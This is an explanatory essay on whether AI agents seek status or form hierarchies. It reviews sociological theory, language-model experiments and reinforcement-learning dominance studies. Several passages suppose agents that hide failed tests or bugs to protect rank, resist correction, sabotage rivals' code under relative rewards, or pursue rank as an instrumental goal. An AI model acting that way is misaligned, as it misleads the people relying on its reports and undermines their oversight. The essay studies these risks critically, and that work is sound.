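# Status-seeking and social hierarchy among AI agents as a safety concern

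## Status, hierarchy and the concern about AI agents

Status-seeking among AI agents is a possible safety problem because AI systems that work in groups might act to gain or keep rank over one another, even when that harms the work. Sociologists have long studied how some members of a group come to rank above others, and they have a detailed theory of it, along with experiments and an equation. Research on the same question in AI systems is much newer. Most of it examines how agents respond to rank, and there is far less evidence on whether they pursue it.

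An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing its own actions. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's behaviour is shaped by its memory, tools, surroundings and other agents, as well as by the model. They cite agents in a virtual village that developed routines, held conversations and organised a Valentine's Day party without being programmed to.

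A multi-agent system is a group of agents that communicate, cooperate or compete in a shared setting. In software work, for example, one agent splits a feature request into parts, several others each write a part, and another runs the tests and sends back whatever fails. This is already a small organisation, in which one agent assigns work and another checks it.

### Rank, deference and status-seeking

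An AI agent's rank in a group can come from status, dominance or assigned authority. An agent has status when others respect it or see it as competent. For example, a coding agent has status if the others accept its patches with little checking because its earlier patches worked. An agent is dominant when others yield to it in conflicts. If two agents keep overwriting the same file and the same one always gives up first, the other is dominant. Assigned authority comes from an instruction or a job title. An agent that hands out work has this authority if a developer wrote "you are the team leader" into its instructions, even if its plans are bad.

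Deference, hierarchy and status-seeking are also easy to confuse. Deference means moving one's judgement or action towards another's because of who the other is. An agent that blames a crash on the database is deferring if it switches to blaming the network because a colleague labelled "senior engineer" did so. If it switches because the colleague produced a log file, it is responding to evidence. A hierarchy is a lasting order across a group. For example, over fifty disagreements, agent A usually prevails over B and C, and B usually prevails over C. Status-seeking is acting to raise or protect one's own rank, even when this harms the task, as when an agent leaves its failed test runs out of a report so that the others keep trusting its patches.

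One agent can defer to another once without a hierarchy forming, and a hierarchy can form even if no agent in the group seeks rank. Experimenters can measure deference in a single exchange, but to observe status-seeking, they have to give agents some rank to win or lose and then see whether the agents will give up something else to gain or keep it.

### Expectation states theory

The argument about AI agents relies on expectation states theory, which began as an attempt to explain how hierarchies form in small groups. In the early 1950s the social psychologist Robert Bales watched strangers of equal status solve problems together. Some soon got more chances to speak, contributed more, earned better evaluations and had more influence over the decision, and this order was quite stable once it had emerged. *Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980) adds that when the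 members of a group differ in status from the start, the order seems to appear at once and to follow their ranks in the outside world.

Rank affects who has influence in a group even when it has nothing to do with the task. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) describes a study of bomber crews in which pilots swayed group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held when the pilot was wrong, and also when the crew's task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture.

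The explanation rests on performance expectations, which are beliefs about how useful each member's contributions will be. If one member of a jury has a college degree, the degree is a status cue, or signal of rank. The other jurors expect the graduate to be good at jury work, so they ask for the graduate's opinion. The graduate talks more, the others rate those contributions more highly, and they give way when there is a disagreement. By the end the graduate has supplied much of the verdict, which seems to confirm the expectation even though nobody tested it. The evaluation step is perhaps the most insidious. In an experiment that Berger and colleagues cite in their 1980 review, female college students judged the same scientific article significantly better when it carried a man's name.

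A degree or a military rank can count even on a task it has no bearing on. Berger and colleagues explain this by assuming that people treat a status difference as relevant unless they already believe otherwise. They call this the burden of proof process. A professor and a student who are sure that academic rank has nothing to do with basketball will not use it on the court, but they will use it on an unfamiliar task about which neither has any prior belief. When several cues are present, people combine them, so someone who ranks high on one and low on another ends up in between. Each further cue pointing the same way adds less than the one before.

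The theory is explicitly limited to groups that have a task at which they can succeed or fail, and whose members think it proper to take one another's views into account. It does not cover guests at a party, for example. The coding agents seem to fit the description, at least on the surface.

In this account, people are trying to get the answer right, and they use status as a clue to who is likely to be right. They need not want rank, or even be aware that they are using status this way. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, define performance expectations as non-conscious beliefs that people take for granted. According to the encyclopedia entry *Expectation States Theory*, the theory treats a person "only as if he or she performed the operations" in its models. This makes the theory easier to apply to machines, because it doesn't require a view about what goes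 on inside them. The theory explains deference and hierarchy, but it doesn't explain status-seeking.

### The experiment with Air Force sergeants

The classic test is an experiment by Berger and colleagues, published in a journal in 1972, on 180 staff sergeants of the US Air Force. The sergeants worked in pairs without seeing each other. The experimenters told each man that his partner was either an airman third class, well below him, or a captain, well above him. In fact, both were staff sergeants. The supposed partner always came from a distant unit, so that no one could think he was under the other's command.

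On each trial, a sergeant looked at a large rectangle made up of small black and white rectangles and judged whether it contained more black or more white. The experimenters had chosen patterns for which the two answers were about equally likely. They told the men that a correct answer existed and that finding it took an ability called "contrast sensitivity", unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent. Each man pressed a button for his first choice, saw a light that supposedly showed his partner's choice, and then made a final choice. The experimenters controlled the lights and made them show disagreement on nearly every trial. They stressed that taking advice was legitimate and that only the final answer mattered. They counted how often a man stayed with his first answer after a disagreement.

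Some of the men learned only their partner's rank. Others also learned whether their partner had scored higher or lower than they had on the army's general classification test, and the higher score went with the higher rank. A third group learned all this and also that people with higher scores did better at contrast sensitivity.

| What the sergeant knew | Stayed, partner "an airman" | Stayed, partner "a captain" |
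|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 81% | 75% |
| Rank and test score | 82% | 74% |
| Rank, test score and its link to the task | 88% | 74% |

The gaps in every row run in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect of rank alone is small. Going by the published means and standard deviations, the six-point gap in the first row is about 1.5 standard errors, which would not normally be significant by itself. The gaps in the other rows are about 2.7 and 4.1 standard errors. An earlier experiment by James Moore adds some support. Moore told 85 junior college students that their partner came either from a nearby high school or from Stanford, and the students yielded more often when they thought the partner was from Stanford. The effect was about as strong whether or not Moore had also told them that school predicted skill at the task.

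Later researchers turned the theory's prediction into a linear rule. Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, credit it to a 1979 paper by John Fox and James Moore:

P(stay) = m + q × (own expectation − partner's expectation)

P(stay) is the probability that a member keeps their first answer when their partner disagrees. The baseline tendency to reject influence, whoever it comes from, is m, and q measures how much expectations matter in the situation. The difference in brackets is the expectation advantage, which is positive for the higher-status member, negative for the other, and zero between equals.

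Walker and colleagues applied the rule to an invented status difference. They showed young women pairs of paintings, asked which they preferred, and told each woman that her taste was type "S2" and her partner's type "Q2", or the reverse, though the labels meant nothing. They then told some of the women that S2 people had done well at an unrelated puzzle about surviving on the moon, and others that S2 people tended to get better jobs and higher pay. On the contrast task, women with the favoured label kept their first answer in 73% of disagreements after the puzzle story and 68% after the jobs story. Women with the other label kept theirs in 56% after either story. With m = 0.63 and q = 0.20, the rule gave 71% for the favoured label and 56% for the other.

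Those predictions imply an expectation advantage of about 0.37 for the favoured side of a single status difference. This figure can also apply to the sergeants who knew only their partner's rank. Thye and Kalkhoff report m = 0.789 and q = 0.060 from the 1972 data. For a sergeant who thinks his partner is an airman, the rule gives 0.789 + 0.060 × 0.37, or about 81%. For one who thinks his partner is a captain, the advantage is −0.37, which gives about 77%. The observed rates were 81% and 75%. Because m and q come from the same sergeants, this comparison illustrates the rule more than it tests it.

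The two numbers vary widely across the 28 experiments that Thye and Kalkhoff list, with m running from 0.50 to 0.79 and q from almost nothing to 0.22. The sergeants had the highest m, so they were an unusually stubborn group. Equipment also affected the results. One computerised version lowered m by about 0.13 and q by about 0.05 compared with the basic set-up. If changing the apparatus shifts the numbers that much among people, no one should expect a value from human subjects to hold for a language model.

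### The argument about AI agents

The fullest statement of the AI concern comes from Emilio Barkett, who adapted the 1972 experiment for language models. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, gives several reasons why status among AI systems would matter. They read as one argument, but they are separate claims:

1. Language models learn from human text, which is full of status patterns, and so they may reproduce those patterns.
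2. Agents may pursue rank, putting their relative standing ahead of the goal they share.
3. They may deceive in order to get ahead. Barkett compares this with reward hacking, in which a system exploits the way people score it while failing at what they wanted.
4. They may amplify bias, by learning to link credentials, ways of speaking or demographic markers with higher standing. Barkett's precedents are discriminatory patterns in software that screens résumés or predicts reoffending.
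5. They may spread these patterns at great speed. Human hierarchies take time to form, whereas language models interact in millions of settings at once.
6. They may resist correction that threatens their standing. The parallel here is goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an aim that merely happened to go along with reward during training.

Barkett measured only deference, as the share of trials in which a model moved its rating of a film review towards its partner's. The instructions assigned each model a rank, each pair met once, and nothing a model did could change its standing. The experiment can therefore bear on the first claim, but it cannot show an agent seeking status. The thesis argues for its later claims by analogy with other AI failures. Barkett's closing remarks are milder than the introduction, and describe the models' behaviour as more constrained than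 "initially feared".

The claims about deceiving for rank and resisting correction to protect it both presuppose an agent that acts for the sake of its rank, so both fail if the second claim is false. The claims about bias and speed could still be true. A model that gives extra weight to an impressive job title, but pursues no rank of its own, would still pass over good answers from agents with modest titles, and every copy of it could make the same mistake on the same day.

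## Why an AI agent might pursue status

Because expectation states theory does not explain status-seeking, the claim that AI agents may pursue rank needs separate support.

In humans, the wish for rank seems to be partly inborn. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes (2025) traces it to a part of the brain's reward system that Byrnes calls Approval Reward. It makes you feel good when someone you are talking to seems pleased and bad when they seem unhappy, even when you only imagine their reaction. Byrnes argues that this leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and pursue status, and to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* attributes such instincts to genetically fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

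AI agents have no hypothalamus, which is the main reason to doubt that they would care about rank. Byrnes argues that reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, will have no Approval Reward "unless the programmers explicitly put it into the reward function source code". Nobody yet knows how to write that code. The post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* suggests why it would be hard. Men can be attracted to signs of fertility in a woman they know is infertile, so evolution seems to have made them respond to the signs rather than to fertility itself. Status has no fixed set of signs, because its markers differ between cultures and keep changing, yet people still pursue it. A programmer who rewarded an agent for approvals on its code reviews would probably get an agent that wants those approvals rather than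 status.

Lacking an inborn drive for status would not necessarily make an AI agent safe. Byrnes expects agents without Approval Reward to be ruthless, since they would also lack the pride that keeps people honest in private. An agent without the drive could still learn status-seeking from human text or from its training, work out that rank is useful, or follow an instruction to pursue it.

### Imitation of human text

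Byrnes makes an exception for language models. They learn by imitating people, who have Approval Reward, so they show some of the behaviour that goes with it. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, and does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI anyway.

Imitation can produce status-seeking only if human text shows people pursuing rank and the model carries that pursuit into its own actions during a task, without being asked to play a character. The first condition is plainly met, but the second is doubtful. Models learn from bug reports as well as novels about courtiers, and they tend to produce whatever suits the setting. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and described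 a game in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

Imitation can also produce behavior that looks like rivalry but doesn't serve the same purpose. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four agents played a ten-round game in which they chose how much to contribute and could punish one another. Some punished the players who had contributed most, as people might do to weaken a rival. An agent defending its rank would need to keep track of who was threatening it. But these agents singled out the most conspicuous contributor at the very start, before there was any history to react to, and the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it dealt in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12).

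### Training on approval or comparison

Training might also reward an agent for its standing, either through other people's approval or through comparison with rivals.

In a thought experiment by Byrnes, you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want you to notice it following the rules, rather than be proud of following them. An agent that learned from its colleagues' ratings could similarly come to want their approval, and it would then gain as much from hiding a bug as from fixing it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites some related evidence from El and Zou (2025), in which fine-tuning agents towards audience approval in a competitive setting increased harmful behaviour.

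Comparison is easier to misunderstand, because a common way of training language models looks like a contest. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that beat the group's average and less likely to produce the rest:

advantage of an answer = its score − the average score of its group

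If four answers score 10, 6, 6 and 2, the average is 6 and the advantages are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Training then makes the model more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the last.

This does not by itself create a wish to outrank anyone. All four answers come from the same model, which writes each without seeing the others, and nothing in one answer can change another's score. The only way to do better is to write a better answer, or at least one that the scoring program rates more highly. The average is there to show whether a 10 is good for this particular question. Over many samples, subtracting it shrinks the push on the model by a factor of 1 − 1/n, where n is the size of the group, and leaves the direction unchanged. With four answers, the model gets three quarters of the push that the raw scores would have given it. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores,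 which changes how much each question counts.)

Agents rewarded for outscoring one another could learn sabotage if they were able to affect their rivals' scores, much as students graded on a curve can hide library books from one another. Suppose four agents share a code repository during training, and each one's reward is its own score minus the group's average. An agent that raises its own score by 4 also raises the average by 1, so its reward rises by 3. An agent that breaks a rival's code and lowers the rival's score by 12 lowers the average by 3, so its reward also rises by 3. If breaking code is easier than writing it, training will favour sabotage. Seeing rivals' scores is less dangerous than being able to change them, but it would let an agent learn to act differently when it is behind, for example by taking wild risks.

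This happened in an older experiment where the comparison was part of the reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), some reinforcement-learning agents lost reward for having less than another player. They pressed a button that took apples away from a player who had started with more, although this gained them no apples. The programmers had written the penalty for being behind into the reward themselves, which is what Byrnes thinks it would take.

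Selection can have a similar effect without any explicit reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, one population of agents came to produce less text and give less accurate answers, although the agents were not told how the market paid them and received no feedback. The experiment did not select for rank, but if the operators of a multi-agent system kept copying whichever agents the others rated highest, habits that win high ratings could spread in the same way. This is perhaps the best reply to the point about evolution, since it means that a drive could evolve in software too.

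### Rank as a means to other goals

An agent might want rank because rank is useful. Barkett, reviewing research on organisations, notes that people value high positions because they bring deference and control over resources, and that promotion also brings autonomy. An agent could use all three to finish a database migration. If the team leader decides who gets computing time, the agent has a reason to become team leader, even if it has no interest in leading.

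Seeking status as a means to another goal is a case of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Agents with different final goals tend to favour the same intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any goal. For status to be one of these steps, the agent must plan ahead, and higher rank in its group must help it reach its goals. Suppose that success is worth 100 points to the agent, and that leading the team would raise its chance of success from 50% to 70%. Leading then adds 20 points to the agent's expected score, so it has reason to accept up to 20 points' worth of effort, or of damage to the rest of the work, in order to lead.

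An agent that wants rank only for what it brings has no reason to seek a title that carries no control. It also has no reason to compete if a developer has fixed the ranks in advance, or if the group breaks up after one short task and nobody remembers who led it. Designers can therefore weaken this motive by changing what rank brings, but they can't easily do the same to a motive that came from training.

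Status-seeking would be hard to spot in an agent that wants rank only as a means to other goals. People who love status tend to show it off, but such an agent would act modestly if that won it more trust, and would give up its rank as soon as keeping it hindered those goals more than it helped.

### Instructions and personas

The simplest reason an AI agent might pursue status is that a developer told it to, for example by writing "your goal is to be the top-rated agent on this team" in its instructions. A title such as "team leader" gives the agent less reason to seek status, because it assigns a rank without telling the agent to defend it.

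Models are quite good at following instructions about how to value other people's gains. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), researchers told models to be selfish, efficient or averse to inequality and then asked them to divide money. With a few exceptions, the selfish agents took the most for themselves, the efficient ones chose the highest total and the inequality-averse ones chose the smallest gap. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave three models 24 personas, had them play games with a scripted partner and estimated from their choices how much they valued each outcome. One persona cared only about widening the gap between the two players' payoffs. On a scale where −1 means caring about nothing else, its average estimate across the models and games was −0.988.

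*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) told agents how much to care about others. Weaker instructions had less effect than intended, and personas with a target of −0.5 averaged only −0.270. The paper suggests that the agents' built-in helpfulness may have partly overridden the instructions. It also suggests that the set-up may have contributed by making the agents communicate consistently, since human groups that communicate more do better in the same game.

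A prompt can also make agents compete without mentioning rivalry. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution, prompted some agents to care about their own survival and reproduction. One of them reasoned that another agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor. It attacked that agent repeatedly and without provocation, while its victim tried to negotiate with a group of more moral agents. The group eventually eliminated the attacker, which by then had no allies. This behavior is closer to dominance than to status-seeking, but it shows how an agent pursuing a prompted goal can start a contest that the prompt didn't ask for.

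The way people set up a contest also affects how competitively agents behave. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) examined competing debaters for flattery, aggression, expressions of ambition to win and scapegoating (giving opponents bad reviews to protect themselves). A fair judge made competitive behaviour less frequent, but increasing the group from four to ten agents made no significant difference.

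Status-seeking caused by a prompt should in principle stop when someone changes the prompt. It would be a problem for anyone relying on the agents, but it is weak evidence that agents would resist correction to protect their rank.

### The neuralFOMO experiment

All four motives are possible, and *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give anything up to be ahead. Eight models played a point-allocation game in which a model chose one of four options, each giving some points to itself and some to a peer, another model whose moves the researchers made up. The researchers then told the model that it was ahead or behind, by a small or a large margin, and let it change its choice. After that, they revealed the peer's supposed choice and let the model change its own again. The four status cues and four possible peer choices made 16 cases for each of 56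 pairings, or 896 conversations for each of three sets of options.

One set shows clearly what a wish to be ahead would do. Suppose a model values an option at its own points plus b times its lead over the peer, so that b measures how much it cares about the lead:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Value | Best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | 5 − 2b | b is below 0.2 |
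| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 + 3b | b is between 0.2 and 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 + 4b | b is between 2 and 3 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | −1 + 5b | b is above 3 |

A model that cares only about its own points chooses A. B gives it one point less but puts it three points ahead instead of two behind, so even a slight interest in being ahead is enough to make it prefer B to A. A model chooses D only if it values each point of lead more than three times as much as a point of its own.

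The models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Behaviour in the game |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | The most envious; moved to options that hurt the peer badly, even at its own expense |
| Qwen 3 | In one conversation, switched from A to C after an aggressive move by the peer |
| GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Adjusted to the peer's choices, weighing own points against the lead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 | Rigidly chose B, giving ethical reasons |
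| Mistral Small 3.2 | Usually chose B, citing fairness and mutual benefit |
| Grok 3 mini | Put its own points first |

Given the options above, a model that always chooses B has b between 0.2 and 2, and Llama's harsher choices imply that its b is at least 2.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe their three sets of options in ways that don't match the numbers. In the set shown in the table, a model gives up points with each step towards a bigger lead, and this is the only set where that holds throughout. Yet they call this set "increasing gap" and state that earning more points also widens the lead, so that both motives favour the same choice. They present the "decreasing gap" set as the one with a trade-off. Its options are (5, 9), (4, 1), (1, −2) and (−3, −4). Moving from B to C gives up points without increasing the lead, and moving on to D shrinks it.

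The "constant gap" set has a similar problem. Its options are (5, 7), (4, 2), (1, −1) and (−3, −5), so the model is two points behind with A and two ahead with B, C or D. Both players get more from A than from B, so "mutual benefit" is a poor reason for choosing B. There is also no competitive reason to choose C or D over B. The researchers cite Qwen's switch from A to C, which lost it four points, as a clear case of putting relative position first. But Qwen could have had the same lead by choosing B and giving up only one point, so its choice looks like spite or a miscalculation.

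The "self-first" score is also misleading. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far a model prioritises its own points, but they report a score of 0.125 for always choosing B in the constant-gap set. This is the one point the model gives up divided by the eight points between its best and worst results. The score therefore rises as a model gives up more of its own points. When they report that "self-interest" increased from one set of options to the next, the models were sacrificing more. Some of the change in the "gap-focus" score comes from the options alone. A model that always picks B scores 1 in the constant-gap set and 0.8 in the increasing-gap set, because a bigger lead is available there, yet the researchers interpret the drop as a loss of interest in relative gains.

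The choices are still informative because several models gave up a point to avoid being behind, which is hard to explain if they were only maximizing points. But the prompt described the exercise as an evaluation out of 100 points, and Claude justified its lead as reasonable "in a competitive evaluation", so it may have been trying to do well on what it took to be the test. A lead in points is also not status, since nobody in the game respected or deferred to the winner.

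Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models four questionnaires about envy, adapted from ones for people. In one, models rated statements about how painful it is when a named rival outdoes them, and average ratings ran from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. When the statement was about GPT-5 mini being more intelligent, Gemini answered that being surpassed by "a lesser model" was infuriating. These answers are weaker evidence than the choices, because the models gave up nothing by answering and because each statement supplies both the rival and the feeling, so a language model can easily continue in the same tone.

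The questionnaire results are also inconsistent with one another and with the results of the game. Gemini gave the most hostile answers about being outperformed but the most modest ones when comparing itself with an imaginary sibling. GPT-5 mini gave the highest envy ratings, whereas Llama, the most envious player in the game, gave middling ones. On a general scale, the models mostly treated a rival's success as a reason to improve, but the researchers concluded from the workplace questionnaire that models fail to do this. The researchers acknowledge that a model may report emotions it doesn't have.

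### Other tests of relative preferences

Economists usually measure envy with a rule in which a player's utility falls by α for each point they are behind and by β for each point they are ahead. The α term represents envy and the β term represents guilt. A player who enjoyed being ahead would have a negative β.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated both numbers for Google's small Gemma-7B model by having it play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Gemma's α was 0.454, below the human range of about 0.6 to 1.0, and its β was 0.542, well above the usual 0.2 to 0.3. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had already found lower envy and higher guilt in language models than in people. With Gemma's numbers, option A in the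 table above is worth about 4.1 and option B about 2.4, so a model like this would choose A, taking five points and letting the peer have seven. Most of the neuralFOMO models did something else, which suggests the answer depends heavily on the model and the game.

The human figures are also unsettled. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found that a third of its participants put negative weight on the other person's payoff, a larger share than earlier work had found. A model less envious than the average person in an older experiment may therefore still resemble many people.

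The newest evidence comes from games that Abels and colleagues ran with Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Muse Glimmer. Without a persona, these models gave weight mainly to their own payoff and almost none to their partner's payoff or to the gap between the two. This counts against a built-in preference for being ahead, but less strongly than it seems, because the researchers used a single weight for gaps in either direction. A model with that preference would favor a wide gap when it was leading and a narrow one when it was trailing, and the two effects could cancel out.

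Abels and colleagues also gave the models one-off choices adapted from standard tests of how people value their own and others' gains. In these choices, the models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own. The same models were much more selfish in the games, and their one-off choices did not reliably predict how they played. A point-allocation game like neuralFOMO's is closer to the one-off choices, so its results may not carry over to agents that work together over many steps.

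## How reinforcement-learning agents form a dominance hierarchy

AI agents can form a hierarchy without being rewarded for rank. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using agents whose only reward was points in a simple game. The agents settled into a stable order in which some attacked and others yielded. This is dominance rather than status, because the agents yielded to avoid clashes that would lose them points, not out of respect for anyone's competence.

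### The game of Chicken

The agents played Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Two players choose at the same moment whether to attack or yield, which game theorists call playing "hawk" or "dove". Suppose a win is worth 4 points, a tie 3, a loss 1 and a crash 0:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
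| **You yield** | 3 points each | You get 1, opponent gets 4 |
| **You attack** | You get 4, opponent gets 1 | 0 points each |

The game has two stable outcomes, and in both, one player attacks while the other yields. The attacker would drop from 4 points to 3 by yielding, and the yielder would drop from 1 to 0 by attacking, so neither gains by changing alone. Mutual yielding is unstable because either player could gain a point by attacking. The rules treat the players identically, so they don't determine which one attacks.

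Experience can settle it. If your opponent attacks with probability p, your average score is:

attacking: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p

yielding: 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 3 − 2p

Yielding is better once the other agent attacks more than half the time. Suppose that, by chance, agent A attacks 60% of the time and agent B 40%. B would average 1.8 points by yielding and 1.6 by attacking, so B learns to yield more. A would average 2.4 by attacking and 2.2 by yielding, so A learns to attack more. By the time they reach 80% and 20%, each agent's better choice earns 0.6 points more than the other choice, up from 0.2. The difference between the agents keeps growing until A always attacks and B always yields.

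This depends on crashes being worse than losses, because otherwise an agent would have no reason to yield. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, found something similar in simulated animals that learned from the rewards and penalties of fighting. When fighting carried no penalty, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed.

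One agent can also learn to yield to another in more practical tasks. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. One agent learned to go straight across while the other learned to step aside or wait, although the researchers had expected them to share the effort of avoiding each other. The agent that happened to reach its goal first during training was the one that learned to go straight.

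### The Chicken Coop experiment

Rachum and colleagues extended Chicken to groups of six, in a game they call Chicken Coop. In each round, the program paired the agents at random and each pair played once. Each agent could observe only its opponent's identity, as a number. Each agent had its own neural network, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updated after every 512 rounds. The researchers trained 300 populations separately.

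Their payoffs were harsher than the ones above, with 5 points for a win, 0 for a tie, −2 for a loss and −10 for a crash. With these numbers, an agent should yield once its opponent attacks more than 5/13 (about 38%) of the time.

An agent's aggressiveness is the share of its rounds in which it attacks. Rapport is the difference between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other. If A attacks B in 90% of their meetings and B attacks A in 10%, their rapport is 0.8. The researchers counted the more aggressive agent as dominant when rapport was above 0.55. A hierarchy is linear if it has no cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The six agents can then be ranked so that each dominates all those below it.

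The populations settled into 248 distinct hierarchies. Only 17 contained cycles, so 93% were linear. Six agents make 15 pairs, and either member of each pair could be dominant, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which 720 are linear. If a coin toss had decided each pair, about 2% of the hierarchies would have been linear.

Which agent ended up on top seems to have been arbitrary. Most of the hierarchies appeared in only one population each, and none appeared in more than three. If each population's hierarchy were drawn at random from the 720 possible linear orders, we would expect about 245 different orders, very close to the number the researchers found.

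Rachum and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed to know whom they were playing. They replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a share of rounds that ranged from none to all, and trained ten populations at each level. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more rapport they developed. An agent that can't tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike, so it can't attack those below it and yield to those above.

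Hiding identities would not necessarily make the agents equal. Suppose two of the six always attack and the other four always yield. An attacker meets another attacker in 20% of its rounds, which is below the 38% threshold, so it should keep attacking. A yielder meets an attacker in 40% of its rounds, just above the threshold, so it should keep yielding. Anonymous agents could therefore still divide into two classes, but the two attackers would crash whenever they met.

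The researchers compared the agents' hierarchies with those of hens and mice. In both the mice and the agents, cycles were rarest at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

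### Winner and loser effects

The yielding calculation explains why one agent in each pair becomes dominant, but not why these pairwise relationships form a ranking. The payoffs also allow a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* describes biologists' two main explanations for linear hierarchies in animals. One is that the hierarchy reflects differences the animals had from the start, such as in strength. The other is that fighting changes the animals. An animal that wins becomes more likely to beat other opponents, including ones it has never met (the winner effect), and an animal that loses becomes more likely to lose to them (the loser effect). According to *Game theory in biology*, these effects are common but not universal.

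Either explanation could apply to learning agents. Neural networks start with random weights, so one agent might begin slightly more inclined to attack everyone. Winner and loser effects could come from generalisation. An agent uses the same network against all its opponents, so an update that makes it attack agent 2 may also make it attack agent 5. Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals also generalised from one opponent to another. When the survivors of a group met new opponents of equal fighting ability, those that had ranked at the top tended to win and those that had ranked lower tended to lose. The loser effect was noticeably stronger.

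Rachum and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their experiments supports it. They put some agents from a trained population into a new population with untrained agents, then trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the ranks among the newcomers matched those of the original population with a median fidelity of 80%, whereas guessing would have got half of the pairs right.

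This is surprising because the experienced agents took no part in the newcomers' games with one another. They could influence those games only by treating each newcomer as they had treated the agent that previously had its number. A newcomer that both attacked would learn to yield to them, and one that both yielded to would learn to attack. For this to affect games between newcomers, each must have applied what it had learned to other opponents, a pattern known as winner and loser effects.

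A rough calculation gives a result close to the observed one if we assume that two newcomers end up in the right order whenever an experienced agent ranked between them in the original hierarchy, and in a random order otherwise. Over all the ways of choosing two experienced agents from a linear hierarchy of six, five of the six pairs of newcomers, or 83%, are in the right order in the median case. Generalisation therefore seems enough to explain how the order passed to a new population. Random starting differences can't explain it, since the newcomers' initial settings were unrelated to the old hierarchy, but such differences may have helped form the original hierarchies.

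### Forgetting and turnover

Winner and loser effects can create a hierarchy only if their influence lasts until the next conflict. A model by Eric Bonabeau and colleagues, introduced in *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies* (1995), shows how this depends on memory. Each agent has a score h that starts at zero. When agents i and j fight, the probability that i wins is:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (hᵢ − hⱼ)))

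The number η sets how strongly the difference in scores affects who wins. In the simplest version, the winner's score goes up by 1 and the loser's goes down by 1. Every score shrinks by a fraction μ at each time step, so old fights gradually stop mattering.

Two equal agents with η = 1 and μ = 0.1 each have a 50% chance of winning their first fight. The winner's score becomes 1 and the loser's becomes −1. These scores then shrink to 0.9 and −0.9, which gives the winner an 86% chance of winning again. If the two don't fight for another ten steps, that chance falls to 65%, and after twenty steps it falls to 55%.

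Whether a hierarchy lasts depends on whether the agents fight again before they forget. Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, derive the tipping point for two agents. Equality is stable as long as the probability of a fight at each step is below:

μ / (η × (1 − μ))

With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.11. If the agents fight more than once every nine steps on average, one of them pulls ahead for good; if they fight less often, any lead fades. In a large group the threshold is twice as high. If agents in a large group forget more than a third of their scores at each step, the threshold exceeds 1, so no hierarchy can form however often they fight.

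The model assumes that winning a conflict makes an agent more likely to win later ones, whereas the agents in Chicken Coop learned to attack or yield because it earned them points. Under the model, a designer could also weaken a hierarchy without hiding agents' identities, by making conflicts rarer or making agents forget them sooner.

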